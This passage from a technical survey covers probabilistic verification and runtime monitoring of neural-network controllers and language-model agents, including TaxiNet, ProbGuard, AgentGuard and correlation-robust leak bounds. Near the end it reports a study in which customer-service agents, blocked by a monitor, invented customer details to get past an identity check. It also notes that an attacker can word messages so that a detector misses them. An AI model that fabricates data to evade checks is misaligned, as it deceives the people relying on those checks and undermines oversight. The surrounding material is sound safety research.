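The size of the table depends on the number of states and reports, not on the size of the network, so a network with a billion parameters is no harder to include than one with ten.

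### The TaxiNet runway study

Boeing developed TaxiNet, a 24-layer network, for an experimental system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. From each image, the network estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its angle to it. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) modelled this system as a small Markov chain in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, building on their work in controller synthesis.

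The chain divides the 16-metre taxiway into five bands and the aircraft's heading into left, straight and right. At each step the network estimates the band and heading, the controller commands left, right or straight on, and the aircraft moves accordingly. All the randomness comes from the network. PRISM computes the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway within a given number of steps, and the probability that it turns more than 35 degrees from the line, after which it would be hard to manoeuvre.

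The perception model comes from 11,108 test images. The table shows the counts for heading, with the estimated probabilities in brackets.

| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (0.675) | 2,139 (0.304) | 148 (0.021) |
| Left | 91 (0.043) | 2,010 (0.957) | 0 (0) |
| Right | 744 (0.377) | 211 (0.107) | 1,017 (0.516) |

Overall, the network reported the correct heading for 70.0% of the images and the correct band for 62.4%. Its errors are lopsided. It reported 30% of the straight headings as left, and the controller steers right when the reported heading is left.

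Păsăreanu and colleagues present the risks as curves, but the published probabilities are enough to work out the risk over two moves by hand. An aircraft that starts on the line and points straight ahead receives a wrong command to steer right with probability 0.27. It then points right, and with probability 0.037 it receives another command to steer right, which takes it past the 35-degree limit. The risk of this sequence is therefore about 0.01. The mirror-image sequence to the left adds almost nothing, because the network recognises left headings well.

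A run-time check can lower the risk by rejecting images on which the network is likely to be wrong. The check in this study is a set of rules about the values of certain neurons. A decision-tree program extracted these rules from a separate set of 5,554 images. One rule covered 755 of those images, and the network's estimate was off by more than one metre or five degrees for all of them. If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and after ten failures in a row it aborts.

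Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 passed. Accuracy on these rose to 76% for heading and 65.8% for the band. A new perception model built from these images alone gave lower probabilities for both kinds of failure. The hand-calculated probability for two moves fell from 0.0098 to 0.0043, so a modest gain in accuracy more than halved this risk.

Under the model, the chance of ten rejections in a row is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. This assumes every new image is an independent draw, which is doubtful if darkness caused the first rejection. A later section covers such correlated errors and new environments. The model also treats errors in position and heading as independent of each other, which keeps it small.

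### Point estimates and intervals

The probabilities in the TaxiNet chain are point estimates, or single best guesses from the counts. They are good for comparisons, such as whether a check helps or which misreading does the most damage. They can also expose a bad design, because a controller that fails with the measured error rates needs a better network or a different rule. In the slides for *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Pasareanu answers the objection that test data may be unrepresentative by saying that the system should be safe at least in this average case. Passing such a test is therefore necessary for safety but does not establish it.

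To claim that a risk is below a limit, the analyst needs an interval. If the robot's network misses the obstacle in 10 of 100 images, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for its miss rate is 0.049 to 0.176, and the crash probability lies between 0.046 and 0.058, so the analyst cannot tell whether the robot meets a limit of 0.05. With 1,000 misses in 10,000 images, the crash probability lies between 0.0503 and 0.0515, and the analyst can say with 95% confidence that the robot exceeds the limit. Both results apply only to conditions like those in which the images were taken.

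TaxiNet never reported a left heading as right in 2,101 images, so the point-estimate model gives this error a probability of zero. But the same data are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a probability of up to 0.0014.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also computed intervals for the runway system, using a tool called FACT. It derives a formula for the failure probability in terms of the unknown error rates, then finds the formula's lowest and highest values over the confidence intervals for those rates. The formula grows quickly with the number of steps. PRISM handled a horizon of 30 with point estimates in less than 0.1 seconds, but FACT could not get past a horizon of 4 in two hours. Even reaching 4 required deleting every transition with a count of zero, which removes the errors that the test set was too small to reveal. In the one case where FACT could run both with and without those transitions,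 deleting them barely changed the interval.

### Error rates that change within a state

Confidence intervals also don't account for how the network's error rate can vary within a single state of the model, which covers a range of real positions. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this variation for a car that brakes when a network detects an obstacle ahead.

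Their method has three steps:

1. Divide the distance to the obstacle into bins.
2. Compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for the average detection probability in each bin, dividing the permitted error probability among the bins.
3. Widen each interval on both sides by an estimate of how much the detection probability changes within the bin.

The estimate in the last step comes from logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve of detection probability against distance. The widened intervals form an interval MDP, which PRISM can check without FACT's formulas.

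In one test, a simulated detector follows a known curve, with a detection probability of 0.62 at 30 metres, 0.50 at 35 metres and 0.38 at 40 metres. If it detects the car in half of 2,000 images from this ten-metre range, the 95% interval for its average detection probability is 0.48 to 0.52, which excludes the true value of 0.38 at 40 metres. Widening the interval on each side by 0.24, the change in detection probability across the range, gives 0.23 to 0.77. This covers every distance in the bin but is much wider than necessary. A one-metre bin around 35 metres needs an extra margin of only 0.025, but it contains perhaps 200 images, so its interval is already 0.43 to 0.57 before widening. Narrower bins therefore reduce the added margin but increase the statistical uncertainty, because each bin contains fewer images.

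Cleaveland and colleagues prove that the true probability of avoiding a crash lies within the computed range with the chosen confidence. The proof requires the added margin to be at least as large as the real change within each bin, and the model of the car and its controller to cover every possible movement. The method does not guarantee that the margin is large enough, because the real detection curve may be steeper in places than the fitted one.

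They tested the method in the driving simulator CARLA with YOLO11, a widely used object detector. In 500 runs at a constant 6 metres per second, they collected 181,000 images with known distances. They then ran the braking system 500 times, starting 50 metres away at 20 metres per second, and the car crashed in 330 of those runs. The true crash probability is therefore between 0.62 and 0.70 with 95% confidence.

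For every bin width, the range from the full method contained this interval. Without the added margin, the range contained it only when the bins were small. The model with point estimates also gave a range, because the model of the car's movement leaves some choices open, but that range missed the true probability at every bin width. Using the fitted curve and its confidence interval in place of the bins failed when the bins were small, because the detector's real behaviour does not follow that curve exactly.

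This is unusually direct evidence, since few studies compare a computed probability with actual crash counts. It covers one detector, one obstacle and one starting position in a simulator. The ranges also became very wide for large bins. The Clopper–Pearson step treats the 181,000 images as independent, although they came from only 500 runs.

### Changing light

An error rate averaged over all test images can differ from the network's error rate in every condition that occurs. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) split the TaxiNet images into bright and dark. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but 53.87% of the dark ones.

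They built a separate perception model for each condition, this time with joint error rates for position and heading. A scenario is a fixed number of steps, here 20, in one condition. For each starting state, the checker computes the probability of failing during the scenario and the probability of ending it in each safe state. Chaining these results gives the failure probability over several scenarios without running the checker again. Suppose a scenario that starts in state 1 fails with probability 0.2, ends in state 1 with probability 0.6 and ends in state 2 with probability 0.2, while one that starts in state 2 fails with probability 0.1. Starting from state 1, the probability of failing at some point in two consecutive scenarios is then 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34.

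The next table gives the failure probability over 40 steps for an aircraft that starts on the line and points straight ahead with probability at least 0.9. Each figure is the worst case over all ways of distributing the remaining probability.

| Lighting | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 |
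| All images pooled | 0.307 |

The pooled model describes an aircraft whose lighting conditions change at random at every step. It overstates the risk tenfold for an aircraft that taxis in daylight, and gives little more than half the true risk for one that taxis in the dark.

An operator often cannot predict the order in which scenarios will occur. Watson and colleagues handle this with a condition on the probabilities of the starting states. Suppose that whenever the condition holds at the start of a scenario, the scenario fails with probability at most ε, and the condition holds again at the end for the runs that have not failed. Any sequence of k scenarios then fails with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k. A solver for logical constraints can test whether a proposed condition has these two properties.

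For bright scenarios, the rule works with ε = 0.01, which gives a bound of 0.10 after ten scenarios and 0.63 after a hundred. For any mixture of bright and dark scenarios, the smallest ε reported is 0.306, and the bound reaches 0.97 after ten. The rule is more useful when a scenario can be perfectly safe. In a model of a small racing car that senses the track with a laser scanner, the bound is 0 for any number of straight segments. Four right turns had a failure probability of 0.069 and four left turns 0.338, so the designers would know to work on left turns.

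Chaining also saves time. Preparing the TaxiNet scenarios took about 80 seconds, and any sequence then needed almost no further computation. PRISM took 482 seconds for a single sequence of 64 bright scenarios.

All these probabilities are point estimates, and Watson and colleagues advise caution about their absolute size because the vehicle models are so coarse. The method also covers only the listed conditions, so it omits dusk, which is neither bright nor dark. Watson and colleagues leave gradual changes in conditions to future work.

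### Choosing a controller to suit the network

The studies so far take the controller as given. If the analyst knows how often the network is wrong, the controller can allow for it. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for this called DeepDECS.

The main example is a mobile robot that may meet another moving object on its way between two points. The object is nearby with probability 0.8, and if it is nearby, it is on a collision course with probability 0.25. A network predicts from the object's relative position and motion whether it is on a collision course, and the controller decides whether the robot waits or goes on. The robot has to finish without a collision with probability at least 0.9, and quickly if possible. Always going on would cause a collision with probability 0.8 × 0.25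 = 0.2, so the robot has to wait at least some of the time.

DeepDECS runs one or more checks on each of the network's predictions and builds a separate confusion matrix for each combination of results. One check is whether the network's confidence is at least 0.8 after a correction that brings it closer to the network's actual accuracy. The counts in the matrices come from 49,000 test samples.

| Confidence | True situation | Samples | Correct predictions |
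|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.8 | Collision course | 2,482 | 93% |
| At least 0.8 | No collision course | 26,361 | 95% |
| Below 0.8 | Collision course | 3,139 | 89% |
| Below 0.8 | No collision course | 17,018 | 50% |

Given the model's 0.25 probability of a collision course, these counts imply that a confident warning is correct 82% of the time and an unconfident one only 46%. A good controller might therefore always wait after a confident warning but only sometimes after an unconfident one.

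The controller therefore has four settings, one waiting probability for each combination of prediction and confidence. Calinescu and colleagues varied each setting from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which gives 14,641 controllers. They used PRISM to compute the collision probability and expected travel time of each, then kept the controllers that met the requirement and that no other controller beat on both measures.

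A second check tests whether small changes to the input would change the prediction. The checks improved the available trade-offs, and using two checks gave the best results. For comparison, Calinescu and colleagues also designed controllers as if the network were always right. These controllers' actual safety and travel times usually differed from the predicted ones, and only two of the predicted results met the safety requirement.

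Adding a check provably never makes the best achievable result worse, since the controller can ignore it. Even a check that is always wrong helps, because its errors show up in the counts and the controller can do the opposite of what it suggests. A controller with perfect perception can also provably match any controller that relies on a network, so if no controller with perfect perception meets a requirement, training a better network won't help.

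Calinescu and colleagues say the resulting controllers are guaranteed to meet their requirements. The guarantee applies when the network's true error rates equal the measured ones, because the method uses point estimates without intervals. A controller that only just reaches 0.9 in the model could fall short in operation, so a designer would want some margin. Calinescu and colleagues tested the method in simulations of the robot and of a system that keeps drivers of partly automated cars attentive. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) extends the method to changing environments by measuring the error rates of an updated network and computing a new controller while the system runs.

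### Requirements that hold for any network

An analyst can also determine which reports from the network would keep the system safe, without using error rates. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) do this for the TaxiNet system in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*. They first confirm that the controller is safe with perfect perception. They then let the network report anything and compute the weakest assumption, a small state machine that accepts exactly the sequences of reports that keep the aircraft safe.

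To build it, a program marks the failure states in a model of the controller and aircraft. It then works backwards to find every point from which the aircraft can no longer avoid failure, whatever the network reports next, and forbids the reports that lead there. The reports still allowed often include some inaccurate ones. For example, in a version with three positions across the taxiway, when the aircraft is on the right and pointing right, the network may report either the true state or one of two wrong ones, "right and straight" and "centre and pointing right", because the controller steers left in all three cases.

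Developers can use such rules to test or train the network, and an operator can run the state machine as a monitor that stops the aircraft at the first forbidden report. In the model, the monitored aircraft never fails, however bad the network is. This guarantee requires a correct model of the controller and the aircraft, and a safe way to stop, but no representative test images.

The monitors are small. For three positions, the state machine has 7 states, while the model of the controller and aircraft has 99. For 101 positions, the state machine has 301 states and the model has 92,709. Computing the larger state machine took 82 seconds.

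A monitor that stops the aircraft too often is useless, and we can use measured error rates to calculate how often it would stop. With the rates published for one version of TaxiNet in the three-position model, the monitor stops the aircraft within the first two reports with a probability of about 0.08. Păsăreanu and colleagues found that the probability of a stop approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network.

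## Simulating learned systems and monitoring them in operation

An analyst who cannot analyse a learned component directly may still be able to run the complete system many times and count the failures. The runs can come from a simulator before deployment, or from logs of the system in operation, which are used to train a monitor to recognise problems early.

### Statistical model checking

In statistical model checking, the software simulates the controller and its environment together, tests each finished run against the formal requirement, and reports the share of runs that met it, with a margin of error. By the sample-size formula used earlier for single transitions, about 18,400 runs are enough to estimate any such probability to within 0.01 at 95% confidence. This number does not depend on how many states the system has, even if there are infinitely many. The simulator stores only the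 current state, and it can handle a controller with memory because the controller keeps its memory during the run.

*Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2022) analyzes neural controllers with a method the group introduced in 2020, apparently the first of its kind. The simulator passes the current state of an MDP to the network, receives an action, and samples the next state from the MDP's transition probabilities. If the network picks an action that is unavailable in the current state, the run moves to a "stalled" state.

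The test case was Racetrack, a game on a grid in which a car has to reach the goal line without hitting a wall. At each step, the controller can change the car's horizontal and vertical speed by one unit each. The track is slippery, so the change fails with probability 0.2 and the car keeps its current speed and direction. The networks had two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and training rewarded them for reaching the goal quickly and penalised crashes.

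Gros and colleagues estimated the network's crash probability from a standing start in every cell of three maps. It was mostly below 0.1 on the smallest map but exceeded 0.5 over large areas of the other two. They then made the track more slippery, so that half of all speed changes failed, and used an ordinary model checker to compute the highest probability of reaching the goal that any controller could achieve. The network came close to this optimum only near the goal line, so the slipperier surface explained only part of its failures.

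The maps also revealed faults that did not show in the average reward per run, the usual measure of training progress. On one map, the average reward rose slightly between 70,000 and 90,000 training runs, but the probability of reaching the goal from an area near the start dropped below 0.25. On a ring-shaped map, a network trained only from the starting line found the goal by the bottom route first and never learned to drive the top half. Its developers could correct this by starting training runs from random cells.

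The method also scaled well when Gros and colleagues divided the cells of one map into smaller ones until the MDP had almost 150 million states. The number of runs per starting cell hardly changed, and the time per cell grew only in proportion to the size of the map. Testing every cell still took a lot of computation, and the scaling experiments used 158,377 hours of processing time. The 95% confidence also applies to each cell separately, so up to one estimate in twenty may be off by more than 0.01.

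### Rare failures and open choices

If none of 18,400 runs ends in a crash, the analyst can conclude with 95% confidence only that the crash probability is below about 0.00016. Showing that it is below one in a billion would take about three billion runs without a crash. Rare events don't cause this problem in model checking, because a model checker adds up the probabilities of all runs that end in a crash.

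Simulation also requires a policy that settles every choice in the model. If the user does not supply one, many tools pick uniformly at random among the available actions. For the robot from the first section, which can move fast or slowly, this gives a crash probability of 0.08, compared with 0.10 under the worst policy and 0.04 under the best. The simulated figure is correct for a robot that chooses its speed at random at every step, but it does not bound the crash probability under other policies. On the Racetrack, a random driver almost never reached the goal. Some tools try many policies in search of a bad one, but they can miss the worst.

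*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* notes that the method also needs an executable formal model of the task. In the Racetrack experiments, the network received the exact position and speed. Gros and colleagues left networks that process camera images to future work.

The main obstacle to simulating language models is time. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) simulated a population in which a language model controlled a single agent. Twenty runs were enough for the required precision because the results varied little, but they took 8,917 seconds, compared with about two seconds without the language model. At that speed, 18,400 runs one after another would take about 95 days.

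### ProbGuard: predicting violations from a learned chain

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor that learns a small Markov chain from logged runs and checks the chain while the system operates, to judge how the current run is likely to end. The monitor needs no access to the controller, which may be a language model, another kind of network or ordinary code.

One example is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. An expert first chooses predicates, which are true-or-false statements about the situation. Here they are "the stove is on", "the robot is in the kitchen" and "the time limit has passed". Each combination of truth values is a state of the chain.

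The program then counts the transitions between states in the logs. Many possible transitions will be missing from a short log, so it adds 1 to the count of every transition that the expert considers possible:

P(s, s′) = (n(s, s′) + 1) / (n(s) + k).

Here n(s, s′) is the number of observed transitions from s to s′, n(s) is the total number of transitions from s, and k is the number of possible next states. This is called Laplace smoothing.

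Suppose the robot has left the kitchen with the stove on. In 27 logged steps from this state, it returned 16 times, stayed away within the limit 10 times and exceeded the limit once. After smoothing, the probabilities are 17/30, 11/30 and 2/30. If the robot always turns off the stove when it returns, the probability that it ever exceeds the limit is 2/(17 + 2), or about 0.105. Without smoothing it would be 1/17, or about 0.059.

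The monitor gets this figure from PRISM with the query P=? [G ¬unsafe], where G means "at every step". The result, here 0.895, is the probability of staying safe from the current state onwards. If it is below a threshold θ, the monitor intervenes. With θ = 0.9 it would intervene here, but only because of the smoothing. The chain stays fixed during operation, so the program can compute the probability for every state in advance and look it up in less than 50 milliseconds.

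The monitor's predictions also depend on which predicates it uses. In this example, the predicates record whether the time limit has passed but not how long the robot has been away, so the monitor predicts the same risk after one minute as after nine. Wang and colleagues name this kind of lost history as a main threat to the validity of their results.

### Warnings in simulated traffic

Wang and colleagues tested the monitor on Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. Some traffic rules have a deadline, such as the rule to stop within ten seconds when the light ahead is yellow. For these rules, the program adds a countdown to the state of the chain and treats the state as unsafe if the countdown runs out.

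The table gives the average time in seconds between the first warning and the violation in seven scenarios. A higher threshold makes the monitor stricter. The last row shows the false alarm rate on safe runs from six other kinds of traffic situation.

| Rule | θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| Stop at red light, first scenario | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 |
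| Stop at red light, second scenario | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 |
| Stop at red light, third scenario | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 |
| No collision, first scenario | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 |
| No collision, second scenario | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 |
| Yield in traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| False alarms | 0% | 75% | 100% |

The monitor warned before every violation. At θ = 0.3 it warned up to 15.84 seconds ahead with no false alarms, but this was the best of seven results. In three scenarios the warning came less than a second ahead, which is too late for most interventions. The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came at a threshold where the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe case.

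An earlier monitor, REDriver, measures how close the car is to breaking a rule. At its most sensitive setting, it warned earlier than ProbGuard at θ = 0.3 in three scenarios, later in two and equally early in two. Wang and colleagues report ProbGuard's false alarms but not REDriver's, so it is unclear which monitor is better overall.

The false alarms also suggest that the predicted probabilities are inaccurate. The expected value of an accurate risk prediction stays constant along a run. By Ville's inequality, if 5% of runs end in a violation, an accurate prediction reaches 50% in at most 10% of runs. At θ = 0.5, the false-alarm rate was 75%. Unless violations were common in the situations used for this test, the learned chains greatly overstated the risk.

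This would not be surprising, as Wang and colleagues learned each chain from only 30 runs, which they acknowledge is well below what their PAC guarantee requires. To get within 0.1 of the true probability at 95% confidence, they would need between 185 and 1,016 runs for driving, and between 530 and 100,000 for household tasks. The driving figures are for a weaker guarantee without smoothing, in which any transition missing from the log has probability zero. With smoothing, the number of runs required becomes impractical because the car stays in the same abstract state for more than 99.9% of steps. Small errors in the transition probabilities can then grow by a factor of ten million or more in the final answer.

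### Household tasks

In the household experiments, GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, controlled a simulated robot. Wang and colleagues again learned each chain from 30 runs. When the monitor predicted a violation, it either stopped the robot or added a warning to the language model's prompt. The warning included the rule at risk, the current state and the evidence for the prediction.

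| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of the original task completion. A monitor that cancelled a random half of all runs at the start would halve both unsafe behaviour and task completion. Every setting in the table did better than random cancellation, and the warnings did best by a wide margin, so the predictions contained useful information.

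The warnings did not make the robot more productive. Without a monitor, the two percentages add up to 100%, apart from rounding, which suggests that every run either broke a rule or finished its task safely. With warnings, about 38% of runs did neither. On balance, the monitor replaced unsafe runs with unfinished tasks, and it also left unfinished about 12% of all runs that would have ended well.

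### Can an uncertified monitor be useful?

The household results don't depend on the accuracy of the learned chain. Wang and colleagues ran the robot with and without the monitor and counted the outcomes, which is statistical model checking of the monitored system. With enough independent runs, an operator could bound that system's unsafe rate on tasks like those in the test with high confidence, even if every probability in the chain were wrong.

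A monitor without a certificate can therefore be useful for triggering warnings if the operator has measured how well the warnings work. The operator should not treat the predicted probability as a measurement. For instance, a reported 99% chance of staying safe would not justify leaving the robot unsupervised, because 30 runs per chain are too few to support that figure.

A certified monitor is possible when a complete model of the system is available. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (van der Maas and Junges, 2025) describes a car whose sensor reports "dry" or "icy" but cannot distinguish an icy road from the ground beside the road. The probability that the car has left the road is 0.10 after the readings dry and icy, and 0.59 after dry, icy and icy. For runs of up to three readings and a risk limit of 0.25, a monitor that raises an alarm after two icy readings in a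 row is correct, because it catches every sequence with a risk above the limit and raises no alarm on a sequence with a risk below it.

Their program uses active automata learning to learn such monitors as small state machines. A separate check searches for a sequence of readings that the proposed monitor misjudges. The check is coNP-hard, so it can take very long in the worst case, but it proved some monitors correct on 10²² sequences. The proof depends on a known model with exact probabilities, which operators of language-model agents usually lack. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) instead bound the probability that an agent breaks a security policy, regardless of how its detectors' errors are correlated.

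### Learning the model while the agent works

ProbGuard's chain does not change after deployment, but *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) proposes updating the model continuously. The developer lists the states and actions in a configuration file. The software then records each step the agent takes, updates the transition counts of an MDP and regularly runs Storm on the MDP. The example is RepairAgent, a language-model agent that fixes software bugs with 14 tools. Its states include "understand the bug", "collect information" and "try to fix the bug". An operator could monitor the probability of a successful fix or the expected number of remaining steps, and stop an agent that seems to be repeating steps without making progress.

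AgentGuard is a proof of concept, and Koohestani reports no measurements of its effect on safety. The developer has to define the states by hand, and rechecking the whole model after each batch of steps can be slow.

*TriCEGAR*, a follow-up by Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues (2026), learns the states from logs. It fits a decision tree that predicts which tool the agent will use next, and each leaf becomes a state. This can merge a safe situation with a dangerous one if the agent tends to use the same tool in both. In a test on synthetic sequences of file operations, 1,000 normal and 1,000 abnormal, the software detected unusual lengths and unusual ratios of reading to writing, but raised many false alarms about the ratio. Koohestani and colleagues plan to split states that are too coarse, but have not yet built that step.

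Both systems query the MDP for its best case, such as the highest probability of success or the lowest probability of failure over all ways of choosing tools. These figures can look good even when the agent chooses badly. The lowest crash probability for the robot from the first section is 0.04, so a monitor that warns above 0.05 would give no warning even if the robot always moved fast. The log records the agent's choices, so the software could estimate the induced chain and check that instead.

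*Toward Safe LLM Agents* shows how little evidence there is for monitors of this kind. Of the 38 studies it covers, only ProbGuard uses a probabilistic model, and AgentGuard is not included. The survey gives ProbGuard's result on early warnings its lowest grade of certainty, which means further studies would probably find substantially different figures.

The survey also found that guarantees for agents cover single actions or short sequences, while real tasks can involve hundreds of actions. Blocking individual actions may not be enough to make a task safe. In one study of customer-service agents, a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked one route, the agents often invented customer details to get past the identity check. The survey suggests that probabilistic monitors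 could avoid this problem by warning a person instead of blocking the agent. The household experiments did not test this, because their warnings went to the language model.

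## When the computed probability does not hold for the real system

The probability that a model checker computes for a model can be wrong for the real system if perception errors occur in runs, if the environment changes after the analyst collects the test data, or if the software computes something slightly different from the mathematics. Each of these problems has at least a partial remedy.

### Errors that occur together

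Suppose a car fails to brake only if its camera network misreads three frames in a row, and it misreads each frame with probability 0.1. If the errors are independent, braking fails with probability 0.1³ = 0.001. If whatever causes the first error always causes the other two, the probability is 0.1. The network's confusion matrix is the same in both cases because it counts each image separately.

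Most real causes lie in between. Suppose there is fog on one drive in ten, and the network misreads 55% of frames in fog and 5% in clear air. The average error rate is still 0.1, but the probability of three errors in a row is 0.1 × 0.55³ + 0.9 × 0.05³, or about 0.017, which is 17 times the probability for independent errors.

A Markov chain with a single perception table treats errors at different steps as independent, because each new report depends only on the current state. An analyst who knows what causes the errors can add that cause to the state, as Watson and colleagues did with bright and dark scenes. Another option is to measure how often all three frames are wrong together. This takes more data, because showing with 95% confidence that the joint error rate is below 0.001 requires about 3,000 independent sequences without a triple error.

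If the cause is unknown, the analyst can still compute the worst case over all possible correlations. The probability that several events all happen is at most the smallest of their probabilities, and the probability that at least one happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. For the car, the worst case is 0.1.

### Bounding an agent's risk under any correlation

Solko-Breslin and colleagues apply this idea to AI agents that handle confidential files. In their example, an agent runs a redaction tool on one file, merges the result with a second file and sends the merged file to an outside company. A detector gives the first file a 0.9 probability of being sensitive and the second 0.2. The redaction tool fails with probability 0.1. The agent leaks sensitive data if the first file is sensitive and the redaction fails, or if the second file is sensitive.

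If the events are independent, the probability of a leak is 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272. In the worst case, the redaction fails only when the first file is sensitive, which gives 0.1, and the second file is sensitive only on other occasions, which adds 0.2 for a total of 0.3. A monitor that blocks actions with a risk of 0.3 or more would block this one if it used the worst case, but not if it assumed independence.

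For longer tasks, a program can find the worst case by treating the probability of each combination of true and false facts as an unknown. It maximises the total probability of the combinations that end in a leak, subject to all the probabilities adding up to 1 and matching the known rates. With 40 facts there are about a trillion combinations, far too many for a monitor that has to decide before the agent acts.

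Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore keep only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts. They add constraints that every real distribution satisfies, including that the matrix of these probabilities be positive semidefinite, which excludes many impossible sets of values. The true worst case satisfies the constraints, so the maximum of the smaller problem can't be lower than the true maximum. It may be higher, because some sets of pair probabilities satisfy the constraints even though no real distribution produces them.

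The tests used 197 command sequences from Intercode and 377 from ATBench, both benchmarks of terminal tasks. On Intercode, the method blocked exactly the actions whose true worst-case risk exceeded the limit of 0.5. A simulation that assumed independence let 30% of those actions through. The method took 0.22 seconds per task on average. On ATBench, with a limit of 0.8, 1.7% of its blocks were unnecessary.

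These tests compared the approximation with exact worst-case values, not with observed leaks. Solko-Breslin and colleagues generated the detector and redaction probabilities at random and left out tasks with more than 12 input facts and rules, for which the exact calculation was infeasible. The results therefore show that the approximation is accurate on small tasks, but they do not measure how often agents leak data.

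Assuming independence can also overstate a risk. If two files are each sensitive with probability 0.2, the probability that at least one is sensitive is 0.36 under independence, but only 0.2 if they are always sensitive together. Solko-Breslin and colleagues tested a case where they specified that all input files were positively correlated. At a limit of 0.2, only 61% of the blocks made by the simulation that assumed independence were justified, compared with 98% for their method, which can account for known correlations.

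Without such knowledge, the bound becomes useless on long tasks. If an agent merges ten files that are each sensitive with probability 0.1, the worst-case probability that the merged file is sensitive is 1. The method also needs a model of what each tool does to sensitive data, which is hard to supply when the agent writes its own scripts. It also assumes that attackers cannot change the tools' failure rates, but an attacker can raise a detector's failure rate by wording a message so that the detector misses it. Allowing for correlation does not help against that.

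### Checking a model against a new environment

A change in error rates between testing and operation is a case of distribution shift. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, compute the probability that a new environment still fits an existing model. They divide the state space into tiles and count the perception system's estimates in each tile. They then build an interval MDP from Clopper–Pearson intervals for these frequencies, and use PRISM to compute the lowest probability of success that the intervals allow.

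They then collect data in the new environment. For each tile, they start with a uniform prior over the error rates and update it with the new counts, which gives a probability distribution over the true rates. The probability that the tile still fits is the share of this distribution inside the original intervals.

For example, the robot's camera network missed the obstacle in 10 of 100 test images, which gave an interval of 0.049 to 0.176 for its miss rate. Suppose it misses 30 of 200 images in a new building. About 82% of the updated distribution for the miss rate then lies inside the old interval. With 60 misses in 200 images, almost none of the distribution would lie inside it.

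The final guarantee is that the new environment fits the model with a certain probability, and if it does, the system succeeds with at least the verified probability. Wider intervals in the model make a fit more likely but lower the success probability that can be verified.

### The goal-reaching and mountain-car results

The main experiment simulates an agent in a 12-by-12 area with barriers on two sides. The agent must get within 2 units of a waypoint in fewer than 100 steps. It knows its own position but receives noisy estimates of the waypoint's position. The noise is synthetic, so the experiment uses no camera or neural network. The model has 576 tiles, with 200 estimates collected in each.

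The verified probability of success was at least 0.69 from the far corner and 0.84 from a point near the waypoint. To simulate a changed environment, Peper and colleagues added a constant offset to the estimates and ran the agent 1,000 times for each offset. In this test, the verified range for the original environment was 0.58 to 1. The table shows the results without an offset and for five of the ten offsets.

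| Offset | Observed success rate | Reported probability that the model fits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (four data sets) | 1.000 | 0.65 to 0.78 |
| 2.45 | 0.505 | 0 |
| 2.50 | 0.405 | 0 |
| 2.60 | 0.263 | 0 |
| 2.80 | 0.092 | 0 |
| 3.00 | 0.025 | 0 |

Without the validation step, an operator would have expected a success rate of at least 0.58 even where the true rate was about 0.025. The step separated the two groups perfectly, but the test was easy because Peper and colleagues left out all offsets between 0 and 2.45, which they could not clearly label as inside or outside the model. The step is therefore untested on moderate shifts, which an operator could easily overlook.

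Reducing the width of the tiles from 1.0 to 0.5 raised the verified lower bound on the probability of success from 0.036 to 0.9998 for the same agent. The bound of 0.69 also came from tiles of width 0.5, so other settings must have differed between the two experiments.

The second experiment does include a vision network. A car in a valley has to build up momentum to reach the top of a hill, and the network estimates its position from images with added noise. The model has 1,008 tiles, with 100 images for each. For two starting states, PRISM verified that the car reaches the top within 200 steps with a probability of at least 0.9991. In both, the car is already high on the slope, at or near its top speed and only a few steps from the goal, so the result does not cover building up momentum. The validation data had the same noise level as the original data, so this experiment did not test a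 shift either.

### What the validation figure leaves out

The reported probability of a fit is the median over all tiles, but the guarantee requires the new environment to fit in every tile at once. A median of 0.78 means only that at least half of the tiles have a probability of 0.78 or more. If a lighting change made the network fail in 40% of the tiles, the median could stay high.

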